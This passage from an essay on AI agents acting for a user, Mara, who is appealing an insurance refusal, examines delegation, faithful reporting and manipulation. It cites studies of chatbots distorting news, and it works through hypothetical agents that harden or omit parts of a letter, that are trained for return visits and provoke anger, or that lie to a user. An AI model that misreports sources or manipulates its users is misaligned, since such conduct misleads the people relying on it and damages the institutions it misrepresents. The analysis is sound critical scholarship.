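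That reasoning applies to three things the insurer might ask for on its website. Suppose Mara has told her agent to do whatever the appeal requires. If the insurer asks her to accept letters by email, her instruction covers it, since she would expect something of the sort and can change it later. If the insurer asks for permission to obtain her complete medical file, her instruction doesn't cover it. She may have expected to send physiotherapy records, but a complete file contains much more, and she can't undo the disclosure. If the insurer asks her to accept $700 in full settlement of the claim, the agent should certainly stop, because accepting would end the dispute she asked it to pursue.

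So general authority can cover consent to terms that the user could have foreseen and can undo. Anything else needs her specific approval. Specific approval also has a weakness, because she relies on the agent's description. If the agent asks permission to "share records with the insurer" and she taps yes, she may have approved only the description and not the clause. The agent should therefore quote the clause when it asks. It should also ask rarely, because people who get twenty requests a day stop reading them and, like the students, approve things they haven't read.

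### What has to be done in person

Some acts lose their point if someone else does them, though for different reasons.

Moral judgment is the most disputed case. Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who says that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Hills grants that Eleanor may now know that it is wrong. But she doesn't grasp the reasons, so she can't apply them to the next case or act because of them, and Hills thinks that acting well in the full sense requires acting for the right reasons. Suppose Mara wants to name a rude clerk in a complaint, and her agent tells her that this would be unfair. If she drops the name just because the agent said so, the clerk is spared, which is what matters to the clerk, but Mara has learned very little about fairness.

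The objection is that people are sometimes bad judges of their own disputes. Mara is angry, and may do better by taking advice than by trusting her own view of the clerk. That seems true, but Hills's argument is compatible with taking advice. It supports using an agent that gives its reasons, for instance that the clerk was reading from a script, over one that only delivers a verdict. Mara can then see the point for herself or reject it.

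Britain already lets people appoint a proxy to cast their vote, but one person can act for at most four others, no more than two of whom may live in the UK. An agent voting for a million users would far exceed that limit. Even if every user gave it honest instructions, many would say something like "vote for whoever suits me best", and one company's model would then make political choices for a large number of people. An agent can help users compare the candidates' policies without raising this problem, as long as the users make the choice themselves.

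An oath personally obliges the speaker to tell the truth and exposes her to punishment if she lies. Software can't take that on for her. Courts also generally expect a sworn statement to rest on the witness's own knowledge. Mara knows whether she went to physiotherapy, while her agent has only seen the calendar entries.

An apology depends on the feelings of the person making it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that the idea of remorse makes no sense for a machine, so an agent can't be sorry on its own account or on Mara's. It can help her find the words, as a friend might, if she means them. People notice when nobody seems to have meant the words. In February 2023, staff at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent students a message of consolation after a mass shooting at another university, and acknowledged in a note at the bottom that they had used ChatGPT. Students objected, and the college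 apologised.

Mara's appeal may contain one of these acts, since many forms end with a declaration that everything in them is true to the best of the signer's knowledge. Her agent can fill in every other field, but it should leave the declaration for her to sign. It should first show her the completed form and the records it is attaching, so that she doesn't vouch for statements she has never read.

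## Faithful and distorted reports of what an institution says

Mara's appeal depends on her agent's account of what the insurer wrote. If that account is wrong, she can be diligent and honest and still respond to things the insurer never said. Fidelity means that the agent's report matches what the institution said, including the emphasis, the certainty and who said it. Any failure of fidelity is a distortion, even if nobody intended it.

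A faithful report can be false. Suppose the insurer has Mara's physiotherapy records, but someone filed them under another patient's name. If the insurer writes that it has no documentation, the agent is faithful when it tells Mara that the insurer says so. Fidelity also differs from neutrality, or not taking sides. The insurer has taken a side, and an agent that softened the refusal to seem balanced would mislead Mara about how firm it is.

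Copying doesn't guarantee fidelity either. The agent could quote only the sentence in which the insurer declines to pay. Every word would be the insurer's, but Mara would wrongly think the matter was closed. Copying out the whole letter would be faithful but useless to someone who wanted a summary. Every summary leaves something out, so the agent needs a way to decide what to omit.

One reasonable test of the summary has two parts. If Mara read the letter afterwards, nothing in it should make her wish she had acted differently. And if the employee who wrote the letter read the summary, he should be able to agree that this is what the insurer said. The first part depends on what Mara is deciding, so the summary can omit details she doesn't need, such as the insurer's fax number. The second part applies whatever she is deciding, because her purposes don't change what the insurer said.

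### Six kinds of distortion

In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists check AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results, and a companion guide, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sorts the failures into 38 types. Many of these concern links and sources. Six broader kinds cover most of what could go wrong with a letter like Mara's. The news examples come from the two documents.

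| Kind of distortion | In an answer about the news | In a report of Mara's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events. Researchers had enough data to study only 29 of the 219. | The agent doesn't mention the doctor's note. |
| Overgeneralising | ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in the UK and Europe. The figure was for the UK alone. | "Your plan doesn't cover knee scans." |
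| Changed certainty | The US Geological Survey's model gave a 35% chance that an earthquake had killed 10,000 to 100,000 people. Gemini reported an estimate that the toll "could exceed 10,000". | "A doctor's note will settle it." |
| Misattribution | ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with a minister's description of a minerals deal. | "Your doctor has no record of your physiotherapy." |
| Blending of sources | Perplexity ran together opposing sides' claims about Ukraine and NATO without saying who had made which. | The agent gives a 60-day deadline that it found on a web page about another plan. |
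| Opinion given as fact | Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. | "You aren't entitled to this money." |

These kinds of distortion overlap, and one sentence can combine several. Blending is especially hard for a reader to spot because each piece is true of something. Mara's agent may have her letter, her policy, the insurer's website and general knowledge to draw on at once, and a sentence it writes about a deadline doesn't show which of these it came from.

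Many distortions involve only a single word. ChatGPT told testers at the Spanish broadcaster RTVE that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but the article it cited had suggested that he lacked "preparation". A voter might forgive one more easily than the other. For Mara, the most important word is the "may" in the sentence about the doctor's note.

### Three summaries of one letter

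A faithful summary of the insurer's letter can be short:

> Your insurer has refused to pay the $1,400 for your knee scan. It says it has no documentation of six weeks of physiotherapy. A doctor's note may be enough, and you have 180 days to appeal.

Mara phones her doctor's office and asks for a note. Because she knows the note might not be enough, she also asks the physiotherapy clinic for its records. The agent's report leaves out the claim number, the insurer's address and several paragraphs of standard wording, none of which she needs yet.

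Now suppose the agent drops the doctor's note:

> Your insurer has refused to pay the $1,400 for your knee scan because it has no documentation of six weeks of physiotherapy. You have 180 days to appeal.

Each statement is correct, but Mara now thinks that appealing means writing a formal argument and collecting every attendance record. With six months to do it, she puts it off, and she may decide the money isn't worth the trouble.

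In the last version, the agent hardens the refusal:

> Your insurer has rejected your $1,400 claim because you did not complete the six weeks of physiotherapy it requires. You can appeal within 180 days, but you would have to prove that you completed them.

The insurer wrote that it lacked documents, and the agent turned this into a statement about what Mara did. If she completed the treatment, she will think the insurer is calling her a liar, and she may send a furious letter denying an accusation it never made. If she missed some sessions, she may pay because she assumes the insurer has found out.

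Mara has some chance of catching the falsehood in the hardened summary, because she knows whether she went to physiotherapy. When the agent leaves out the doctor's note, the summary contains no false statement for her to notice. Similarly, a developer who checks only that each sentence in a summary has support in the original would flag the hardened version but miss the omission. To find omissions, the developer has to list everything in the letter that could change the user's next step and check whether the summary includes it.

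### What the agent owes the insurer

Mara's agent works for her, and whether it also owes her insurer anything usually doesn't matter, because giving her the accurate account she needs also treats the insurer fairly. The question matters when a distortion does her no harm. Suppose the hardened summary makes her so angry that she appeals the same day and wins. She is better off, but she keeps telling her friends that the insurer accused her of skipping treatment, when it made no such accusation.

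There is a simple argument that this wrongs the insurer:

1. When someone reports that a party said something, hearers hold that party answerable for it.
2. A party should have to answer only for what it said or authorised.
3. A distorted report leads hearers to hold the insurer answerable for something it neither said nor authorised.
4. So the distortion wrongs the insurer, even if it helps Mara.

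The evidence suggests that hearers blame both the AI and the institution for errors, though the first premise is open to doubt because hearers may know that AI makes mistakes and blame only the AI. The EBU cites a BBC survey in which 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. Few readers check the original to find out who made the mistake. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, only 4% of people in a 2026 Reuters Institute survey said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source.

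The second premise can also apply to an insurer, even though it is a company with no feelings to hurt and plenty of lawyers. The employee who takes Mara's angry call has feelings, and institutions depend on their reputations to do their work. In a BBC test, ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared the man convicted of the crime, when the new investigation had actually begun during his appeal. The mistake made the police look slower to act than they were, and the BBC journalist who checked the answer called it "materially unfair" to them.

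When an agent reports what an institution said, it owes the institution accuracy, correct attribution, and enough context to preserve the meaning. The agent doesn't have to make the institution look good or keep quiet about its faults. For example, a lawyer who receives an offer from the other side has to report its terms correctly to her client, but can then tell him that the offer is an insult.

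### Who voices, who composes and who is committed

The sociologist Erving Goffman explained in *Footing* (1979) why talk of "the speaker" is often too simple. He separated three roles: the party who voices the words, the party who composes them, and the party who is committed to what they say. In ordinary conversation one person usually fills all three. When a press secretary reads out a statement, she voices words that a speechwriter composed and that commit the president. (Goffman called the committed party the principal, which is a different use of the word from the principal whom an agent serves.)

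When Mara's agent summarises the letter, it takes over the voicing and the composing, but the insurer remains the committed party and will have to answer for wording it never saw. If the agent uses quotation marks, it promises that the committed party chose the words, so an altered quotation is worse than a loose paraphrase. In the EBU study, the journalists found significant problems with direct quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Perplexity, for example, changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

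Misattribution often presents someone who only reported a position as holding it. In an answer to testers at the Swedish broadcaster SVT, Gemini wrote that critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, "including SVT", argued that his reforms had undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported the criticism. In Goffman's terms, it had voiced the words, but Gemini presented it as committed to them. This is a serious charge against a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality. It also misleads readers about how much weight to give the claim, because a politician's critics and a public broadcaster deserve different amounts. Readers can't use Goldman's tests for choosing between experts if they have the wrong expert's name.

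Suppose Mara's insurer took its six-week rule from a guideline published by an association of radiologists. If the agent calls the rule the insurer's own invention, she will blame the company for a medical judgment the radiologists made. If the agent tells her that radiologists turned down her scan, she will think doctors have looked at her knee. The agent can avoid both mistakes by saying that the insurer refused the claim and cited the radiologists' guideline.

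### What translators promise

Translators also write words that someone else will be held responsible for, and they have long argued about what they owe and to whom. The German scholar Christiane Nord worked within a theory that judges a translation by how well it serves its purpose, but she worried that a client's purpose could then justify almost any change to the original. In *Translating as a Purposeful Activity* (1997), she added a principle of loyalty. She uses "fidelity" for a relation between two texts and "loyalty" for the translator's responsibility to people, including the author and the readers. A translator may adapt a text to suit her readers, but she shouldn't contradict what the author meant, and she should tell readers if she departs from what they expect of a translation.

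Nord holds that a translator owes loyalty to both sides, while an agent's loyalty to Mara forbids it to put the insurer's interests ahead of hers. These duties are compatible because Nord asks the translator only to avoid misrepresenting the author, not to advance the author's interests. An agent can owe the insurer the same duty and still work only for Mara.

Andrew Chesterman drafted an oath for translators in his *Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath* (2001), named after Saint Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin. They would swear not to represent their source texts unfairly and to make their translations as accessible as the task allows. They would also promise to be honest about the limits of their competence and to tell clients about problems they couldn't resolve. That last promise would suit an agent well. If a page of the letter was too badly scanned to read, the agent should tell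 Mara, even though its summary would look neater without the admission.

Court interpreters work under stricter rules. The code of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, an American professional body, forbids them to add, omit, explain or paraphrase. They have to keep hedges, false starts and repetitions, and they are supposed to ask when they haven't understood and correct their own errors on the record. Small changes in manner can affect a case. In a study reported in Susan Berk-Seligson's *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), mock jurors heard interpreted testimony with and without the witness's polite forms of address, and thought better of the witness when the interpreter kept them.

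The comparison between court interpreters and agents holds where one person depends on another's wording of what a third party said. It supports keeping the insurer's "may", not guessing at unclear passages, and correcting mistakes openly. It fails on omission, because Mara asked for a summary, which an interpreter's code forbids. A court interpreter is also meant to be independent of both sides, while Mara's agent will go on to argue against the letter it is reporting. An agent trained to win appeals might learn to describe refusals as weaker than they are.

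Enforcement also differs. A court interpreter swears an oath and can lose her certification, while an agent's developer can at least publish how often the agent misreports letters in a test set. But Mara is better placed than a defendant who doesn't speak the court's language, because she can read the original whenever she likes.

### When the institution writes evasively

Suppose instead that the insurer's letter said it was "unable to approve this service at this time", never used the word "refuse", and mentioned the doctor's note in small print on the third page. The insurer saves money whenever a policyholder gives up, so the unclear writing may be deliberate. It seems fair to say that an institution that writes to confuse people has no right to expect an agent to preserve its framing, and that an agent that does so is helping the insurer confuse Mara.

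This is right about presentation. The insurer can object to false reports of what it said, but it can't reasonably object to the agent making the useful part easier for policyholders to find. The agent may put the doctor's note first. It may also replace "unable to approve at this time" with "refused", because the insurer has refused.

But sometimes the content itself is vague. If the insurer asks for "appropriate documentation" and never says what that is, the agent should tell Mara that the insurer hasn't said what would count, not that it wants the clinic's attendance records. She can then ask in writing and hold the insurer to its answer. American courts generally read ambiguous wording in an insurance policy against the insurer that drafted it, so an agent that replaced an ambiguous clause with one clear reading could hide an argument she might have won.

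The agent also can't tell from one letter whether an institution is being evasive. The insurer might have written "may be enough" to keep its options open, or an honest employee might have written it knowing that a colleague will make the decision. If the agent could depart from a faithful report whenever it judged an institution to be evasive, users would get the least reliable reports in their most hostile disputes. An agent that finds the letter vague can say so, as long as Mara can tell that this is the agent's own opinion.

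### Reporting and commenting

Users want an agent to comment on what an institution says as well as report it. Mara would like to know whether doctors' notes usually work and whether the refusal is unusual, and the insurer is unlikely to tell her. She only needs to be able to distinguish the insurer's statements from the agent's. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sets the same standard for news, under which assistants should clearly separate sourced material from their own statements.

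Assistants often distort what a source said by adding a single adjective. ChatGPT told testers at the Belgian broadcaster RTBF that President Trump had often set tariff rates by "simplistic, even flawed" methods, and cited RTBF, which had used neither word. A verb can also distort a report. If an agent writes that an insurer "claims" to have no documentation, it hints that the insurer is lying, while "says" leaves this open. Readers tend to attribute such comments to the source the answer names, because it mentions no one else. Evaluators at the Dutch broadcaster NOS worried about this when ChatGPT described some climate measures as "positive" in an answer otherwise based on NOS reports.

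An assistant can also report a source's failure to mention something as a negative answer. Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the website, he hadn't. Mara's agent would make the same mistake if it found no mention of late appeals in the letter and told her that the insurer doesn't accept them.

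The agent can use plain language to separate what the institution said from its own opinion. It might write, "The insurer says a doctor's note may be enough. My guess is that it will be, but I haven't seen this insurer's rules." Labelling every sentence this way would be tiresome. In a short summary, it is enough to give the insurer's statements first and the agent's opinion after them.

### How often assistants distort the news

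Nobody seems to have published a large study of how agents report letters from insurers, so the best evidence comes from news. In early 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar tested eight chatbots for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. They gave the chatbots excerpts from 200 news articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. All the excerpts were ones for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the chatbots still answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The chatbots had to find a source from an excerpt, which is harder than naming the sender of a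 letter.

The EBU study, published in October 2025, assessed whole answers. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, and some broadcasters added others about local news. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible, and lifted any technical blocks that would have kept them out. Then 271 journalists rated the answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context, without knowing which assistant had produced each one. An issue counted as significant if it had a material effect, which for accuracy meant that it could materially mislead a reader.

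The journalists rated 3,062 answers, and the main figures rest on the 2,709 answers to the common questions. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of these, serious sourcing problems in 31%, major accuracy problems in 20%, and seriously inadequate context in 14%. The 45% includes answers that were correct but gave no links, so it is not the share of false answers. Gemini's poor sourcing also raised it considerably. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 15% to 24% for the other three assistants. All four did about equally badly on accuracy, with major problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

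The broadcasters had a stake in the result because they were judging how products that compete for their audience treated their work. The report also calls for more control over their content, more prominent links to it and closer attention from regulators. In its press release on the study, the EBU (2025) said that it and its members were pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity and media pluralism. Hiding the assistants' names protects the comparison between assistants, but it doesn't stop a journalist from being strict with all of them. The researchers tried to limit this with shared definitions, worked examples and two rounds of checking. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, with 53% at the German broadcaster DW, and the EBU warns that such differences may partly reflect how strictly each team rated. Nobody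 rated answers written by people on the same scale, so the study can't show how much worse the assistants were than a hurried journalist.

Still, the examples are specific enough for readers to check, and many are plain errors. The journalists tested the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%, although the earlier round had used paid versions of three of the assistants. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%.

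### What newer models do

The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published another round. At a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, it was still calling for rules on the accuracy of AI news. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gives the October 2025 figures as the evidence.

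The closest repeat of the EBU study comes from Poland, where PBC, a company that researches press readership, presented its own version in January 2026. It found a significant error in 46% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 27%, and hallucinations or outdated information in 19%, according to Markowska (2026), in *How artificial intelligence misrepresents the news. PBC analysis*. These figures are close to the EBU's, but PBC put only 60 queries to each of three assistants, and Markowska doesn't say which versions it tested. PBC also has ties to the industry whose articles the assistants were summarising. Significant errors appeared in 33% of answers on topics from national newspapers and 60% of those on specialist subjects such as health, building and gardening. An insurance letter is more like the specialist material, though each of these groups was small.

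Two larger tests had different results. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found much better performance on narrower questions. For two weeks in February 2026, six chatbots answered multiple-choice questions about the same day's BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. In a one-day check without the answer options, average accuracy across the chatbots fell from about 87% to about 71%.

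These scores are compatible with the EBU's because each question covered only one fact, such as a figure or a place. A chatbot could get that fact right and still misattribute everything else in a longer answer. The newer models are probably better at finding facts, but fidelity also requires attributing them correctly.

Suzgun and colleagues also looked at why the chatbots failed, which is more relevant to Mara's letter than the scores are. They used three AI models to classify 1,497 errors, and all three agreed on just over half. In about 71% of the cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful or the wrong source. Sometimes the source was on the right topic but gave different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi said that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but English sources on shipping gave 10% to 12%, and the chatbots answered from those. Misreading the correct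 source caused only 3.3% of the errors, and dropping or misapplying a qualifier, such as reporting a proposed law as enacted, caused 1.5%.

Mara's agent already has the correct source, since the letter is in her inbox. The most common failure, using the wrong source, should therefore be rare when the agent reads the letter. It is more likely when the agent searches for the rules behind the refusal and finds those of a similar plan. The low figure for qualifiers is less reassuring, because the questions mostly asked for names, numbers, places and quotations, and a chatbot could often drop a "may" and still choose the right answer.

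A user's question can also introduce a distortion. When the researchers built a subtle falsehood into the question, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable model went along with the falsehood 64% of the time. Suppose Mara skims the letter and asks, "Why do they say I skipped physiotherapy?" A faithful agent would first tell her that the insurer hasn't said so. An agent that simply answers the question will produce the hardened summary. Links to sources wouldn't necessarily help her spot the problem, since the chatbots that cited sources most often were not reliably the most accurate.

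### Summaries of science

A chatbot can distort a text even when it has been given all of it, as research on summaries of scientific papers shows. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to find conclusions broader than the research supported, such as "the treatment helps patients" in place of "the treatment helped the patients in this trial". Most of the models overgeneralised in this way even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

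Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The ten models tested included ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were new then but are now several generations old. Nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026, so the trend may have reversed. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more careful about the limits of a claim. Readers tend to prefer clear, confident summaries, so a developer who trains a model on their ratings may be training it to drop qualifications.

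Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers test models for this fault and lower their temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Mara can't do much about either. Asking for accuracy may backfire, since in their experiment it made overgeneralised conclusions about twice as likely as simply asking for a summary did. She would do better to ask her agent to copy out every sentence in which the insurer uses "may", "if" or "unless". She can check those sentences, including the one about the doctor's note, against the letter in a minute or two.

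## Manipulation of the user and of the agent

A summary can distort a letter without anyone intending it. Manipulation seems worse, because someone has steered a person's judgment when she expected information. Philosophers mostly agree on clear cases, such as an estate agent who invents a rival buyer, but they disagree about what makes these cases manipulation. The disagreement matters for AI agents because they constantly influence their users, largely by telling them true things, and may have no intentions.

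### Three accounts of manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's choices by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making, such as fear, tiredness or habit. The influence has to be covert because a person who sees how it works can take it into account.

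Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) starts from ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, such as believing what the evidence supports and fearing what is dangerous. A manipulator tries to move someone away from what the manipulator takes to be the ideal. A man who frightens his sister about a danger he believes in isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong. Iago manipulates Othello because he makes him jealous while knowing there is nothing to be jealous of.

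Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022) that manipulation needn't be covert, since people can openly guilt-trip others. On his view, a manipulator wants someone to do, believe or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows her the reasons she has for doing so. He needn't want to deceive her, and may tell her the truth if that works.

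### Testing the accounts

Suppose a developer honestly believes that doctors' notes rarely persuade insurers, and has its agent leave them out of summaries. Mara gets a true but selective account of her letter. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation probably covers this, because the developer intended the omission, Mara can't see it, and the omission exploits her dependence on the agent. Noggle's definition doesn't, because the developer is directing her attention to what it thinks deserves attention. Klenk's doesn't either, provided the developer chose the omission to help her see her real options. If the developer chose it to sell more help with appeals, it would be manipulation under all three definitions.

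The sincere developer still treats Mara badly by settling a question that she should have decided. That may be a reason to call this treatment something else rather than to widen the definition of manipulation.

The accounts divide differently over a nudge that serves the user's interests. Mara puts off paperwork, and her agent has learned that she finishes forms on Sunday evenings, so it reminds her about the appeal then. She would be pleased if she knew. Under the hidden-influence account, the reminder is hard to defend because it makes covert use of a weakness, though the agent could solve the problem by telling her why it chose Sunday. For Noggle, the nudge is harmless because it draws her attention to something that deserves it. Under Klenk's account, the reminder is acceptable because it points to a real deadline, but the choice of Sunday reveals no reason to her, and a strict reading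 would count it as careless. That seems too strict, since considerate friends also think about when to bring things up.

None of the definitions depends on whether Mara would endorse the influence. Her endorsement affects whether the nudge wrongs her, but it doesn't determine whether the nudge is manipulative, because people are often content after being successfully manipulated. A good outcome doesn't determine this either. On Noggle's account, the agent manipulates her if it makes 180 days sound like an emergency and whoever designed the message knows that alarm is unwarranted, even if she needs to appeal.

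The hardest case is a system with no intentions. Suppose the developer trained the agent to maximise the number of users who return the next day, and the training happened to favour certain phrases. Nobody chose the phrases or knows why they work. Under Susser and colleagues' definition and Noggle's, manipulation requires someone with a purpose, so the question becomes what the developer intended, and the developer may never have thought about it. Klenk's account fits better. Strictly, it also requires an aim, but the training target is close to one, and that target includes nothing about whether users see their reasons.

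The drawback is that Klenk's account then applies very widely. An agent trained only to increase return visits would count as careless even when it gave Mara an excellent explanation, because it would have given her a bad one if that had brought her back. Klenk could accept this, much as people say that a trader who is honest only when honesty is profitable isn't really honest. His account therefore works better for judging how a developer built an agent than for judging a single sentence the agent wrote.

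### What a tester would have to show

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, finds that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Its own definition leaves out harm and counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person, intentionally and covertly. Because of the words "as if", a tester can look for a pattern of behaviour without deciding whether the system has a mind.

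| Criterion | What a tester would have to show | Possible evidence about Mara's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Training rewarded changes in the user | The training target counts return visits |
| Intent | The system's behaviour fits the pursuit of that reward | Its wording becomes more heated when a quarrel would keep her in the app, and stays calm otherwise |
| Covertness | Users don't know about the influence | Readers can't say what the summary was steering them towards |
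| Harm | Users end up worse off | They spend more time and worry, for no better result, than readers of a plain summary |

Evidence of an incentive is the easiest to get for anyone with access to the developer's records, but it proves little on its own, since training doesn't always produce the behaviour it rewards. Harm is hard to show because the influence may have changed what the user wants. If Mara now enjoys fighting her insurer, it is unclear whether to judge the result by her present wishes or her original ones.

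Applying Noggle's account requires evidence of what the influencer believed was a fitting response, which a company's emails might provide. Klenk's account requires a history of how the developer chose its methods and what it measured.

### Distortion, persuasion and paternalism

Distortion is not always manipulation, because it can happen by accident. An agent could also manipulate Mara without distorting anything, by showing her the insurer's letter word for word at two in the morning, knowing that she makes bad decisions when she can't sleep.

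Rational persuasion offers someone reasons she can weigh. The agent may warmly tell Mara that she ought to appeal and explain why. But researchers often use "persuasion" for any successful attempt to change a mind, whatever the means. Their effect sizes therefore measure how much people changed their minds and don't by themselves show that anyone manipulated them.

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent, and it can be done openly. If an agent refuses to send a user's angry appeal to her insurer until morning and tells her so, it is paternalistic but not manipulative. If it pretends that the insurer's website is down so that she will sleep on it, it is both. An agent that lies to keep her subscription is manipulative but not paternalistic, because it isn't acting for her good.

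### A summary that makes Mara angry

Suppose Mara's agent summarises the refusal like this:

> Your insurer is refusing to pay a single cent of the $1,400 for your knee scan, and the reason is paperwork. It says it has no documentation of six weeks of physiotherapy. It might accept a doctor's note, or it might not. You have 180 days to fight this, and we can start tonight.

The summary gets the facts right and correctly conveys the uncertainty about the doctor's note. It distorts only the emphasis, making a request for documents look like the start of a fight. Mara stays up until midnight drafting a complaint with the agent, when a call to her doctor's office in the morning might have been enough.

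Whether this is manipulation depends on how the agent came to write that way. If it copied the tone of consumer forums, it just has a bad style. But if the developer trained it to increase return visits, and irritated users returned more often, that would already be manipulation under Klenk's account. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, it would become manipulation only once the developer noticed the pattern and kept it because it was good for business. The influence would then be intentional, and Mara still wouldn't know about it.

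Noggle's account raises the question of whether anger is a fitting response. If the insurer routinely refuses valid claims in the hope that people will give up, Mara has reason to be angry, and a developer that believes this doesn't manipulate her by saying so. Yet this developer would have used anger whether or not the insurer deserved it. Mara could reasonably object even if her anger turned out to be justified, because the developer provoked it for its effect on her use of the app, and Klenk's account explains that objection best.

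A tester could check whether an agent serves its user by giving it some letters that a single phone call would settle and others that require a long dispute. An agent that serves its user would be brief and calm about the letters that need only a phone call. It would also calm her down when she was angrier than the facts warranted, which an agent trained only to keep her coming back has little reason to do.

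### The intermediary's advantages

Mara's agent decides what is on the page, whereas an advertiser has to compete with everything else there for her attention. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people who get their news from several platforms come across some variety whether they want it or not. An agent that browses for its user would control both what reaches her and how it is presented. The researchers call the result "pervasive editorializing" and expect it to change people's beliefs and desires over time.

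The agent has also seen her calendar and her earlier disputes, and it may have learned which phrases get her to act. Kapoor and colleagues count expressing approval or disapproval of her choices as another way the agent can manipulate her. Even a simple remark like "good decision" may matter to someone who has talked to the same agent every day for a year.

The user trusts the agent's voice because it has been useful and because she thinks of it as hers. When the agent repeats a claim from a website, she hears it in the same voice that reminds her about dentist appointments, so she may trust the claim too.

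The evidence supports these advantages unevenly. Even very limited control over wording seems to affect opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and they leaned further towards that side both in their writing and in a later survey. Personal knowledge has had less effect than many people feared. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study with nearly 77,000 participants, found that tailoring arguments to the individual made them only slightly more persuasive, while the models' training and instructions mattered much more. However, the models had fairly little information about each participant, far less than a year of someone's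 email would provide.

### How much AI changes minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human.

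The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
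| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but it made no statistically significant difference to how persuasive they were. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

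Hackenburg and colleagues think the advantage comes from how much information is given. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims was closely correlated with the change in opinion. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same effect. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong.

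The AI used arguments and facts to persuade people, and some participants may have ended up better informed. But reasons help people only if they can weigh them, and 37 claims in 15 minutes are hard to weigh. If false claims work as well as true ones, a developer that selects a system for persuasiveness is under no pressure to keep it accurate. The training would then be careless in Klenk's sense, even though every message looked like an argument.

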